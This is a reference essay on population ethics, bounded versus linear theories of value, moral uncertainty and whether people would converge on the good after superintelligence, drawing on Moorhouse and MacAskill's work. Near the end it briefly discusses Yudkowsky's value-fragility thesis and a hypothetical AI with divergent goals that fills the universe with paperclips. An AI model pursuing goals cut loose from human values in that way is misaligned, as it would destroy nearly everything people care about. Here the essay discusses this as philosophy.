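|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The last two rows show how demanding separate summing can be. Once the total value of goods is near its limit, adding more goods can't offset a bad, so a thousand goods with one bad are worth less than two goods alone.

This effect becomes extreme at the scale of the universe. Suppose common-sense utopia gets halfway to the upper limit of 1 on the value of goods, so that one star system's worth of goods is worth 0.5. If bads mirror goods, one star system's worth of bads is worth −0.5. A civilization that spreads to all 10²² reachable stars and devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to bads would have one star system's worth of bads. Even if its goods bring it practically to the limit of 1, its total value is no more than about 0.5,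 and any further bads would keep it from being mostly great. One part in 10²² of today's global wealth of roughly $400 trillion is about four millionths of a cent.

When a theory assigns more value to the same goods, bads reduce a future's value even more. If common-sense utopia were worth 0.9 instead of 0.5, one star system's worth of bads would reduce the larger civilization's score to about 0.1.

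Goods and bads may not be symmetrical either. Many people think the worst possible world is much worse than the best is good, and it seems one could always make a dystopia twice as bad by doubling its size. MacAskill estimates in draft work that, allowing for moral uncertainty, bads should get about four to ten times as much weight as goods. A future would then have to contain even fewer bads to keep most of its possible value. If goods instead have a higher limit than bads, there is a strange result. If someone kept adding a mixture of many bads and a few goods to an empty world, the world would first get worse and then, once the bads had reached their limit, start to get better.

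This kind of fussiness requires different leaders than the linear kind does. A linear theorist wants a leader who will find the best use of resources and apply it almost everywhere. Someone who sums goods and bads separately can tolerate enormous waste, but wants a leader who will prevent cruelty everywhere.

The strictness of separate summing depends on what counts as a single good or bad. One commenter on the forum summary found the approach implausible partly because the unit could be a moment, a life or a galaxy. If it is a moment, every headache in an otherwise wonderful life is a bad. If it is a life, the headaches are included in the life's overall balance, and only lives that are bad on the whole count against the future. If it is a galaxy, a civilization could contain billions of miserable lives and still have no bads, as long as each galaxy was good on balance. Larger units make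 separate summing more like joint summing, and so more easygoing.

### The theory that stays easygoing

The remaining theories combine a low limit on humanity's contribution with joint summing. They are easygoing because a large civilization can produce enough good to outweigh many bads. If 40% of the reachable stars were as bad as the other 60% were good, the balance would still be worth a fifth of the universe's reachable resources, far more than a near-best future requires under such a theory. Many people who are drawn to an easygoing theory would be horrified to call that future eutopia.

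Moorhouse and MacAskill call their first objection scale-tipping. Suppose *N* goods balance one bad, and a future contains a million galaxies of bads and *N* million galaxies of goods. Its net value is zero, so it is as good as extinction. If a common-sense utopia alone would be near-best, then adding one around a single extra star makes this whole future near-best too, although almost nothing about it has changed.

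To avoid this, a commenter suggested multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that grows more and more slowly. Adding one more star's worth of happy people hardly changes the average or the population size, so the future no longer jumps from worthless to near-best. One of the essay's authors replied that the philosopher Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed such a "variable-value view", and agreed that it avoids scale-tipping. But the author objected that it still has to be difference-making to avoid becoming nearly linear, isn't separable, and probably makes near-term extinction look good. The commenter accepted these points and said he favored the total view anyway.

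The repair has another problem. Because value is proportional to average welfare, a future can be mostly great only if its average is at least about half that of the best feasible future of similar size. If some possible minds could be a thousand times happier than we are, a civilization of ordinary happy people would have about a thousandth of that future's value. Fat tails in the distribution of possible welfare would therefore make the target narrow for the quality of lives, though not for their number.

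The objection to difference-making itself is that it can favor a prospect that is worse for the universe by any reasonable measure. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to contain 0 or 10 units of value. Under plan A, humanity adds 5 units either way, so the universe ends up with 5 or 15. Under plan B, humanity adds 16 units if the rest of the universe is empty and nothing otherwise, so the universe ends up with 16 or 10. Plan B stochastically dominates plan A, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach any given total and more likely to reach some. Yet with the function used above, humanity's contribution is worth 0.92 under plan A and only 0.50 under plan B. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this objection from work by Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Andreas Mogensen and MacAskill.

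A defender of difference-making can reply that the alternative is odd too. If what matters is the total value in the universe, how much risk humanity should take may depend on how many happy aliens live in galaxies nobody will ever observe. On difference-making theories, those aliens are irrelevant, as most people think they should be. But the example shows a drawback of ignoring them completely. Plan B helps most when the universe would otherwise be empty, and that advantage doesn't count if only humanity's contribution matters.

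The worry that such theories favor extinction is harder to answer. If value has an upper limit but no lower one, very bad futures can be far worse than the best future is good. Suppose the net bads in one star system are worth about −1, and each further system adds the same amount. A dystopia across all 10²² stars is then worth −10²², and a one in 10²² chance of it is enough to cancel out an otherwise certain eutopia worth about 1. Such a theory can count most futures as mostly great and still imply that it would be better for humanity to die out. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention one way to avoid this conclusion, which is that aliens might settle the same stars and do even worse if humanity disappeared.

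Adding a lower limit doesn't solve the problem. Near the limit, more bads make almost no difference, so it would be worth taking a 50–50 gamble between an arbitrarily large amount of extra suffering and enough goods to offset the much smaller amount of suffering that already exists. Separate summing with a lower limit has a similar flaw, since adding a few pleasures could justify any amount of further suffering.

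Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill from joint work with Christian Tarsney, gives a reason for limits on value that doesn't rest on difference-making. In its theory, the value of a life or experience depends partly on how many similar ones exist. Near-duplicates add less and less, and their combined value approaches a limit. Because there are only so many kinds of experience, total value is also limited, so no gamble with a tiny probability can have arbitrarily high expected value. The theory also avoids Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any population of excellent ones, because barely good lives cover only a small part of the range of possible experiences.

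This makes a bounded theory more attractive, though it probably wouldn't make eutopia easy to reach. A hundred billion contented humans may cover only a small part of the possible range of good experiences, and a universe of identical blissful minds would cover almost none of it. Someone would still have to create variety well beyond what people want for themselves. Distant aliens also matter again, at least if their experiences resemble ours closely enough to reduce the value of adding more experiences like ours.

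### Do the categories tell us what to believe?

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that an easygoing theory is unlikely to be right, partly because the one they identify is "quite a narrow slice of all possible views". But the number of categories alone can't support this conclusion, because dividing joint theories into ten subtypes and linear theories into one wouldn't change how likely either is to be true.

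The number of separate assumptions an easygoing theory needs could support this claim. Value must have a limit, the limit must apply to humanity's contribution, it must be low, and goods and bads must offset each other before the limit applies. If each assumption had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only about 6%. But people adopt these assumptions together to respect a single intuition, that common-sense utopia is too good to gamble away for a tiny chance of something better. Someone who is very confident in that intuition can reasonably be confident in whatever combination of assumptions preserves it.

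The categories also leave out some theories in between. Suppose we sum goods and bads separately but put the limit much higher, so that *f*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*/*k*), with *k* equal to a thousandth of the value that all reachable resources could produce. A civilization that uses everything at 1% of the best possible efficiency, with one part in 10,000 going to equally weighty bads, would score just over 0.9. On this theory, then, a future can be near-best despite a great deal of waste and some real evil. This result isn't secure, because the score would fall to 0.37 if bads weighed ten times as much.

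Moorhouse and MacAskill briefly consider raising the limit, but object that this brings the theory closer to linear and abandons the intuition about common-sense utopia, which would score about 10⁻¹⁹ here. The second point is a good reason to ask why anyone would hold such a theory, but not to call the theory fussy.

Sublinear theories without a limit have a similar middle ground. If the value of *n* ideal star systems were the logarithm of *n* + 1, common-sense utopia would score 1.4%, but a single ideal galaxy out of 20 billion would score 53%. This works only if the theory applies to humanity's contribution alone, because if it also counted a large background of value elsewhere, value would increase almost linearly with what humanity added. Restricting the theory in this way leads to the same problem with stochastic dominance.

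The objections to each type therefore matter more than the number of types, and they have to be compared with the objections to the alternatives. Linear theories imply that a common-sense utopia is almost worthless compared with a tiny chance of something larger. Under separate summing, one miserable star system can spoil 10²² others. MacAskill and Moorhouse note in their summary that proofs in population ethics show no theory can satisfy every principle that seems obvious, so an implausible consequence isn't enough to rule out an easygoing theory. They have shown that putting a limit on value isn't enough to make eutopia easy, but how unlikely an easygoing theory is still depends on which implausible consequences one is most willing to accept.

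## Choosing when unsure which theory of value is right

Nobody can be sure which theory of value is right, so anyone making decisions about the far future has to take several into account. The most popular rule, which philosophers call maximizing expected choiceworthiness, treats moral uncertainty like ordinary uncertainty. For each option, the decision-maker multiplies its value on each theory by their credence in that theory (the probability they assign to its being true) and adds up the results. They then choose the option with the highest total.

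The rule accounts for both how likely each theory is and how much is at stake. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes someone who is 60% confident that eating meat is fine and 40% confident that it is as bad as cannibalism. If she only slightly prefers the taste of meat, not eating it seems sensible.

### Why the theories have no common unit

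The total makes sense only if a unit of value on one theory can be compared with a unit on another. The axioms of expected utility don't provide such a comparison. Multiplying every value on a theory by 10,000 doesn't change how the theory ranks options and gambles, but it makes the theory count for 10,000 times as much in the total.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give the example of halving average wellbeing to quadruple the population. Average utilitarianism forbids this, and total utilitarianism requires it. Neither theory implies whether wrongly doing it is worse than wrongly not doing it, and some philosophers conclude that such comparisons are never, or almost never, possible.

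The choice of unit for comparing two theories can settle a decision in advance. Suppose total and average utilitarianism agree about worlds with only one person. In a world of eight billion, an extra unit of wellbeing for one person is then worth 1 on total utilitarianism and an eight-billionth on average utilitarianism. Someone weighing both theories would follow total utilitarianism in nearly every real decision, even if they thought average utilitarianism much more likely. If we suppose instead that the theories agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, they would follow average utilitarianism for the same reason.

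### Three theories and two options

Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who divides her credence equally among three utilitarian theories. One is linear and has no limits on value. The other two share a low upper limit that makes them easygoing, but only one has a lower limit.

| Outcome | No limits | Upper and lower limits | Upper limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
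| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average value of common-sense utopia across the three theories is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53. In the essay's version, a guaranteed common-sense utopia is as good as a gamble with a 54% chance of the best feasible future and a 46% chance of extinction.

She then has to choose between a safety-focused option, with a 5% chance of eutopia, 90% of common-sense utopia and 5% of extinction, and an upside-focused option, with a 70% chance of eutopia, 20% of extinction and 10% of dystopia. If eutopia and dystopia have the values of the best and worst feasible futures, the safety-focused option is worth 0.05 on the theory without limits and 0.77 on each of the other two, for an average of 0.53. The upside-focused option is worth 0.6, 0.6 and −999.3 on the three theories,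 for an average of about −333 (this reference's arithmetic).

Almost all of that −333 comes from a 10% chance of dystopia under a single theory. If that were a 10% chance of extinction instead, the upside-focused option would win by 0.70 to 0.53. The upside-focused option stays ahead only if the risk of dystopia is below about 1 in 20,000.

### Changing the scale

These averages assume that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on all three theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this choice entirely arbitrary, with good reason. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the universe humanity could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear theory, this made the best feasible future over a billion times better. Fixing that future's value at 1 would therefore shrink the value of any smaller benefit to less than a billionth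 of what it had been. It would be absurd for a linear theory to lose nearly all its influence because more turned out to be at stake. The same objection applies to equalizing the gap between the worst and best futures.

They consider variance scaling more plausible. This method starts from a fixed probability distribution over outcomes, called a prior, and measures how widely the value of outcomes varies under each theory. It then rescales the theories so that this variation is the same for all. On their assumptions, the two options are about equally good, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

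Pairwise comparison instead puts two theories on a common scale by matching values on which they agree. Bads add up in the same way on the theory without limits and the one with only an upper limit, so the worst future should be equally bad on both. We therefore multiply all the values on the theory without limits by 10,000. The two bounded theories assign the same values to futures better than extinction, so we leave their values unchanged. The safety-focused option now averages (501 + 0.77 + 0.77)/3, or about 167, and the upside-focused option averages (6,000 + 0.6 − 999.3)/3, or about 1,667. The upside-focused option's average is about ten times higher, which matches the essay's finding that this option looks far more attractive under pairwise comparison.

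The next table converts the combined values back to a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. All the figures are this reference's calculations from the essay's three theories, and the two priors for variance scaling are invented.

| Method | Safety-focused | Upside-focused | Common-sense utopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gap from extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 | 0.53 |
| Equal gap from worst to best | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
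| Equal variance, all four outcomes equally likely | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Equal variance, 40% best, 40% common-sense utopia, 19% extinction, 1% worst | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.0003 |

### Are the fairest methods fussy?

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that, under both variance scaling and pairwise comparison, the difference in value between extinction and the best future is larger on the unbounded theory than on either bounded one. The unbounded theory should therefore have the most influence on choices among options that are all better than extinction. They say the fairest methods are in this sense "themselves fussy", though they don't want to push any strong conclusions.

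With pairwise comparison this is clearly right, since common-sense utopia falls to 0.0003. A future can count as mostly great much more easily under variance scaling. With a prior of four equally likely outcomes, a civilization that nearly reaches the upper limit on the bounded theories but achieves only 10% of the best feasible value on the linear one would still count as mostly great, because the bounded theories alone contribute 0.47. With the other prior, the gap between extinction and the best future is about a quarter larger on the theory with both limits than on the theory with none.

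So the result depends on the prior, and it is hard to say what that should be. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord favor a person's "fundamental prior", the probabilities she would assign before seeing any evidence. Because it never changes, new discoveries about the size of the universe can't affect the scale. But few people could state their fundamental prior, and the three philosophers accept that their method would be hard to use in practice. They argue that variance scaling is the best statistical method, but they don't claim that statistical methods are better than other approaches.

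Pairwise comparison has a different weakness. Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* proposes comparing only theories that share strong enough principles, which supports comparing the bounded theories with each other. It is less obvious which principle to use when one theory is linear and the other bounded. Moorhouse and MacAskill rely on agreement about bads. But someone could believe that value has an upper limit and still consider the loss of humanity's whole future as serious as a linear theorist does. On that person's scale, the gap in value between extinction and the best future would be the same size under both theories, and the safety-focused option would win again.

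### When an unlikely theory takes over

The more a method favors high-stakes theories, the less one's credences matter. With pairwise comparison, common-sense utopia counts as mostly great only for someone who is more than 99.994% sure that value has an upper limit (this reference's arithmetic). The essay's value of 0.0001 for common-sense utopia is also generous. If the linear value of a utopia around a single star were 10⁻²² and the theories agreed about how good that utopia is, the linear theory would dominate the decision even at a credence of one in a billion.

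Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that this is a general tendency. As the number of lives at stake grows, maximizing expected value favors whatever is best on the total and critical-level views, even if one has little credence in them. Philosophers call it fanaticism when unlikely theories dominate decisions in this way. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, a woman is almost sure that insects aren't sentient, but she knows that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive, so she devotes nearly all her time and money to helping them, even though she thinks this is almost certainly worthless.

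Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it is unclear whether fanaticism is a mistake, or whether it can reasonably be avoided. But it is especially awkward here, because if a tiny credence in a linear theory can make someone gamble away common-sense utopia, then following the rule for handling uncertainty means going against the intuition that drew her to an easygoing theory.

Moorhouse and MacAskill mention another way to resist. If representatives of different theories could agree on how to share influence before learning what the world is like, the representative of an unbounded theory would most want influence in worlds where people could create far more value than they can in ours, perhaps infinitely more. To get it, she would give up nearly all her influence in worlds like this one.

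### Favorite theories and moral parliaments

The simplest way to avoid comparing theories is to follow whichever one seems most likely. This ignores the stakes, and the result depends on how one counts theories. Suppose someone has 40% credence in the theory without limits and 30% in each of the two bounded ones. Under this rule she takes the upside-focused option, although she has 60% credence in theories on which the safety-focused option is better. If she counted the bounded theories as two versions of one theory, she would take the safety-focused option.

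Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, adds that following a favorite theory can lead to a series of choices that is worse in expectation than the opposite choices, according to every theory one has any credence in. He argues that the same problem affects other approaches that avoid comparing theories, including variance scaling.

A moral parliament is more elaborate. Bostrom and others suggested that one person should decide as if each theory had delegates in a parliament, who debate and make deals. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make this precise by using John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. For each option, one takes the gain on each theory compared with a fallback, raises it to the power of one's credence in that theory, and multiplies the results:

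(gain on theory 1)^(credence in theory 1) × (gain on theory 2)^(credence in theory 2) × …

The best option is the one with the highest product. Changing a theory's units multiplies every option's product by the same number, so the ranking stays the same and the theories don't need a common scale.

This method favors compromise. Suppose option A gives a gain of 1 on one theory and 0 on the other, option C gives the reverse, and option B gives 0.7 on both. With equal credences, B has a product of 0.7. A coin toss between A and C gives an expected gain of 0.5 on each theory, so its product is 0.5.

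However, the solution now depends on the choice of fallback, much as it depended on the choice of scale before. If the fallback for each theory is whichever of the two original options is worse on that theory, the solution is a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the safety-focused option and a one-third chance of the upside-focused one. With that fallback, the stakes make no difference, so the solution would be the same if the −10,000 were −10 million. If the fallback is extinction, the solution is the safety-focused option for certain. Both results are this reference's own arithmetic. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't think any one fallback is uniquely compelling.

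The answer also depends on whether someone considers decisions separately or together. In one example, Jenny has to choose between killing one person and letting two die, and also between giving to extinction-risk reduction and to local homeless people. She has equal credence in two theories. The donation matters much more on one theory, and not killing matters much more on the other. If she takes the decisions one at a time, she should toss a coin for each. If she takes them together, she should support extinction-risk reduction and let the two die, which is nearly the best combination on both theories.

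The same kind of compromise might work for the future as a whole. A civilization could build common-sense utopia in our solar system and use distant galaxies for whatever is best on the linear theory. As long as those uses did no great harm, the result would be worth nearly 1 on the linear theory and at least 0.8 on the bounded ones. But dividing resources this way doesn't settle how much risk to take beforehand, because a civilization that died out couldn't use the galaxies.

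In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) explores a version of internal bargaining that divides a person's resources among moral theories in proportion to their credence in each. A theory with 1% credence would start with 1% of the resources, however high the stakes according to that theory. This limits fanaticism, but a single irreversible decision can't be divided among theories in this way.

In a 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively ranked bargaining below at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. In the published paper (2024), they consider it an open question which approach is better.

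### What easygoing views change about who should lead

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if a near-best future is easy to reach, there is more to gain from ensuring humanity survives. To quantify this in the three-theory example, let *v* be the combined value of common-sense utopia on the same scale as before. Moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to common-sense utopia gains *v* points, while moving one from common-sense utopia to the best feasible future gains 1 − *v* points.

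When the gap between extinction and the best future is the same size on every theory, *v* is 0.53, so the two improvements are almost equally valuable. Someone with 90% credence in the easygoing theories would put *v* at 0.72 and should care much more about securing any decent human-led future than about finding a leader who would build the best one. With pairwise comparison, *v* is 0.001 even at 90% credence, and improving on common-sense utopia is still about a thousand times as important as reaching it. Giving substantial weight to easygoing views makes the ideal leader less important only if the scale keeps the linear theory from dominating the result.

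It doesn't make human leaders interchangeable, because the future also has to be decent. On the easygoing theory without a lower limit, letting a leader take charge would be no better than extinction if he would almost certainly build common-sense utopia but had a 1-in-12,500 chance of creating the worst feasible future instead.

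## Would people in power come to aim at what is best?

Even if very good futures are rare among the possible ones, people might work out what is best and then build it. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with aircraft in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. In the earlier *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill had put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. Some of the arguments about people aiming at the good, and about people with different values making deals, led him to raise his estimate to close to 10%. After analyzing those arguments further, he lowered it slightly, to 5–10%.

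### What aiming at the good requires

Suppose Alice fights poverty because she believes nothing else would do more good. If she would carry on after learning that something else was better, philosophers say she wants the good *de re*, meaning she wants a particular thing that she happens to think is best. If she would switch, she at least partly wants the good *de dicto*, meaning she wants whatever is best, so she also has a reason to find out whether she is mistaken. People fixed on a particular goal will reach a near-best future only if they happen to have picked the right one.

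Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would come to see accurately what is good and aim at it. They call this WAM-convergence (widespread, accurate and motivational), and it fails if any of the three is missing. If only a few powerful people reach the right view, the others may use most of the resources for something else. If everyone agrees on a mistaken view, they will build the wrong future. And if everyone knows what is best but would rather have a private galaxy, they won't act on what they know.

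With convergence this strong, even a global dictatorship could have a good chance of producing a mostly-great future. The dictator would reflect, learn what makes a future valuable, come to want it and mostly succeed. MacAskill was surprised by how many people he talked to believed something like this, including some who doubt that there are objective moral facts. If they are right, it hardly matters which human leads, provided she has time to reflect and is free to act on her conclusions.

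### Agreement today and progress so far

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, and many of their moral disputes are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. So perhaps humanity is already close to agreement.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that these goods are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them while ultimately wanting very different things. This agreement, like the agreement between theories of wellbeing, may end once technology can produce very specific kinds of lives. Most people today also have no settled view on many of the issues that could ruin a future, such as how many people there should be.

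Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the US government pressed the Church to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Whoever controlled the first superintelligent AI might face much less such pressure.

People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more. Similarly, two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions will be close together after ten meters but far apart after a hundred miles. This analogy illustrates the worry but isn't evidence for it, because it assumes that nothing pulls the walkers toward the same destination. If the arguments for one moral view are much better than the rest, more reflection could bring people closer together.

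The history of moral change gives a second reason for hope. Over the last few centuries, attitudes to slavery, democracy and the status of women have improved in much of the world, and most governments that aren't democratic now claim to be. If attitudes improved because people became wiser and better educated, they might keep improving.

But people with modern values will naturally think that history has moved in the right direction. Moorhouse and MacAskill also list other explanations for the trend. Liberal countries may have won the wars and industrialized first. Liberal values may have helped economies that depended on human labor, but superintelligent AI could make that labor worthless. Or countries may have adopted similar values to make trade easier and war less likely. None of these explanations gives much reason to expect further progress.

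By some standards the record is also much worse than it looks. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have over a billion people, so a total utilitarian might regard smaller families as an enormous loss. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900 and now kills tens of billions of animals a year.

Even if past progress was real, what drove it may not solve future problems. Many groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do this, and neither can people who will exist only if someone creates them. Engineers could design digital minds that never complain about their servitude. Others can campaign for them, as some humans do for animals, but the growth of factory farming suggests that such campaigns are much weaker than the interests they oppose.

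### Better advice than anyone has had

Bostrom once compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because he thought they could just barely do philosophy at all. Superintelligent advisers might do it well. They could correct a person's factual mistakes and point out errors in reasoning that the person would then recognize at once. They could also simulate how the person's views would develop over millions of years, from many different starting points.

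Moorhouse and MacAskill think it very likely that AI will make much more reflection possible, but they are less confident that people will act on the results. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is wrong. A religious or environmentalist leader might likewise ask an AI to reason only within her existing commitments.

Others may not want to follow their wiser selves. Suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after long ethical reflection you would see no reason to favor your partner over a stranger. You would probably still buy the present. Hearing the arguments might not change your mind either, because an argument that would persuade you after a million years of study may not persuade you today. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest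 in 2500 BCE.

They suspect that most people today would find such reflection confusing, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or regard their idealized self as unpleasantly alien, but they cite no survey to support this guess. Someone deciding what to do with billions of galaxies might also take more care than someone buying a present.

One way around human reluctance is to let AI systems reflect and act on their conclusions. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to philosophically reflective AIs whose values change as they reflect, once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. A leader would then have to defer only once, which may be easier than accepting one unwelcome conclusion after another. But she would have to give up control without knowing where the reflection would lead, and if she distrusts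 an idealized version of herself, she has little reason to trust an idealized version of an AI.

### Would abundance make altruism cheap?

After superintelligence, the people who decide society's direction might be millions or even billions of times richer than anyone who does so today. Most people care at least a little about doing good, and their personal wants are easier to satisfy than their altruistic ones. So perhaps people this rich would eventually spend nearly everything on altruism.

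A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose someone who spends *c* on herself and *g* on doing good gets a total satisfaction of

*a* × ln(*c*) + *b* × *g*

An extra dollar spent on herself is worth *a*/*c* to her, which falls as she spends more, while an extra dollar spent on doing good is always worth *b*. She therefore spends on herself until *c* equals *a*/*b* and gives away the rest. If *a*/*b* is $10 million a year, she gives away 99% of a $1 billion income. If she cares less about others, she spends more on herself before she starts giving, but she still gives away almost everything if she becomes rich enough.

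Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that most resources will probably go to the desires that are slowest to be satisfied, but they doubt that these will be altruistic. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want as many copies of herself as possible. She might want to collect galaxies, fill them with shrines to herself, or own larger works of art than her rival. If she values each galaxy in her collection at 2 and each galaxy devoted to the good at 1, she will devote none to the good, however many she owns.

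They check the argument against how much billionaires give away now. Billionaires own around $16 trillion, which would earn them $800 billion a year at a 5% real return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that. Across the population, richer people don't seem to give a noticeably larger share, and in rich countries they may give a smaller one.

The 6% figure alone is compatible with very different futures. If the other $750 billion fully satisfied people's other wants, a tenfold rise in income would raise giving to $7.25 trillion, or about 91% of income. But if satisfaction from both giving and other spending grew logarithmically, the share would remain 6% at any income. The comparison between richer and poorer people fits the second possibility better. This comparison is still weak evidence, as Moorhouse and MacAskill say, because some billionaires may plan to give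 later, and because nobody today is rich enough to run out of ways to spend money on influence or status. On the other hand, much philanthropy supports causes that donors like for personal reasons, so the share aimed at whatever is best must be below 6%.

Altruists might also come to own a larger share of wealth over time. People who care about future generations as much as their own have reason to save more, and perhaps to have more children. If patient altruists started with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grew by 4% a year while everyone else's grew by 2%, they would own half after about 240 years. But equally patient people who wanted to collect galaxies would increase their share just as quickly. And 240 years is too long if people make the decisive choices soon after superintelligence arrives and later generations can't reverse them.

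### A dilemma about moral truth

In their main argument against convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill first suppose that there are objective moral facts, as realists believe. The truth is then likely to strike most people as strange, since nothing ensures that it matches what they already want. Philosophers disagree about whether believing a moral claim necessarily gives someone a motive to act on it. If it does, people may avoid learning truths that would require sacrifices, as many people avoid lectures about their duty to give to charity. If it doesn't, they may accept the truth and ignore it, as people do when they believe they ought to give more but don't.

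This half of the dilemma leaves considerable room for hope, and Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves think convergence is more likely if realism is true. Someone who reflects honestly may be persuaded before she realizes what she will have to give up. She also doesn't need to become selfless. If her selfish wants do run out, even a weak desire to do what is right could direct almost all of her resources. So the argument that people would know the truth and not act on it depends partly on the abundance argument failing.

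If there are no such facts, people can more easily be motivated to pursue what is best, but they are less likely to agree on what that is. On the simplest subjectivist view, one outcome is better than another for you if and only if you prefer it. You care much more about avoiding starvation yourself than about a stranger avoiding it, and the stranger has the reverse preference, so the world can't converge on what both of you prefer. On a more sophisticated version, what is better for you depends on what you would prefer after some ideal process of reflection. People would then converge only if reflection led them to almost the same preferences.

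Moorhouse and MacAskill think there are too many "free parameters" for people to converge on the same view. Two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best, including kinds that no human has ever had, and on what sort of brain or computer produces them most efficiently. Other people will differ about what makes a life go well, whether anything besides wellbeing matters, and how quickly the value of each good diminishes as there is more of it. When they reflect, some may trust their intuitions, others may prefer simple theories, and some may refuse to move far from where they began. An antirealist who said that one way of reflecting is objectively correct would bring back the kind of objectivity she rejected.

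If two people faced twenty independent choices like these and had a 90% chance of agreeing on each, they would agree on all twenty only 12% of the time. In reality the choices aren't independent, since people who reason alike about one will often reason alike about others. It also isn't obvious that each disagreement would eliminate much of the value.

A contributor to the online discussion *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* points out that whether people converge is separate from whether realism is true. An antirealist could expect every human to reach the same ideals after enough reflection, while a realist could think that human values are too different ever to converge, even though one set of them is correct. The dilemma is therefore two judgments about what is likely. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that readers who find talk of moral truth confused ask instead which kinds of beings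 would come to agree, and whether the reader would endorse the view those beings agreed on.

### From fragile value to human disagreement

The antirealist half also depends on small differences in values causing very large losses of value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar claim about AI in *Value is Fragile* (2009), arguing that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by minds whose goals derive, in detail and reliably, from human morality. A mind with every human value except the dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect experience until the end of time. Another might enjoy the feeling of helping a friend without ever helping one. A third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky thought there was more than one human value whose omission alone would make the future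 almost worthless, though he didn't think this was true of every value.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's standard image of a worthless future is a universe full of paperclips, made by an AI whose only goal is to make them. In *An even deeper atheism*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) asked whether humans might be "paperclippers" to one another as well. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a universe that endlessly repeated the best experience, or with people living in experience machines. If they still thought so after reflection, Yudkowsky would have to regard their ideal future as nearly worthless. Classical and negative utilitarians often think in similar ways and read the same blogs. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, might prefer it empty.

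Yudkowsky expects an AI's values to go wrong partly because reality corrects false beliefs but not ultimate goals. A false belief leads to failed predictions, but a wrong goal doesn't, so a mind that tries to make its jumbled goals consistent could settle on many different sets of goals. Carlsmith notes that human goals are jumbled too. People share genes, brains and cultures to a degree that humans and AIs don't, but he calls robust convergence among humans a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

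Carlsmith doesn't conclude that everyone else would ruin the future. Taken to its limit, the reasoning would lead you to trust nobody but yourself, and to stop trusting even yourself as soon as a book or a love affair changed you slightly. He thinks a great many humans would do much better than paperclips, and that much of the danger comes from imagining anyone at all as dictator of the universe. But being much better than paperclips is a low standard, which a future worth 5% of the best would meet.

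The closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that Carlsmith has found is "extremal Goodhart". This is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people optimize for it. Two value systems may rank familiar options similarly, but their rankings may diverge in the much larger space that a powerful optimizer searches. The best option under one system may then be no better than a random one under the other. Carlsmith says the argument needs a much fuller account of when and why the rankings diverge.

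A small disagreement about which future is best could lose little of the possible value or almost all of it. Suppose two people, A and B, score every possible future, and their scores jointly follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.9. On average, A's favorite future will be 90% as far above the mean on B's scores as B's own favorite. If an average future is worth nothing and value rises in proportion to score, B loses only a tenth of the value when A's favorite is chosen. But the loss can be much larger if value is fat-tailed. Suppose each additional standard deviation multiplies value by ten, and B's favorite is six standard deviations above the mean. A's favorite, at 5.4, then has only a quarter of the value. And if the correlation disappears among extreme futures, almost all the value is lost. Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth.

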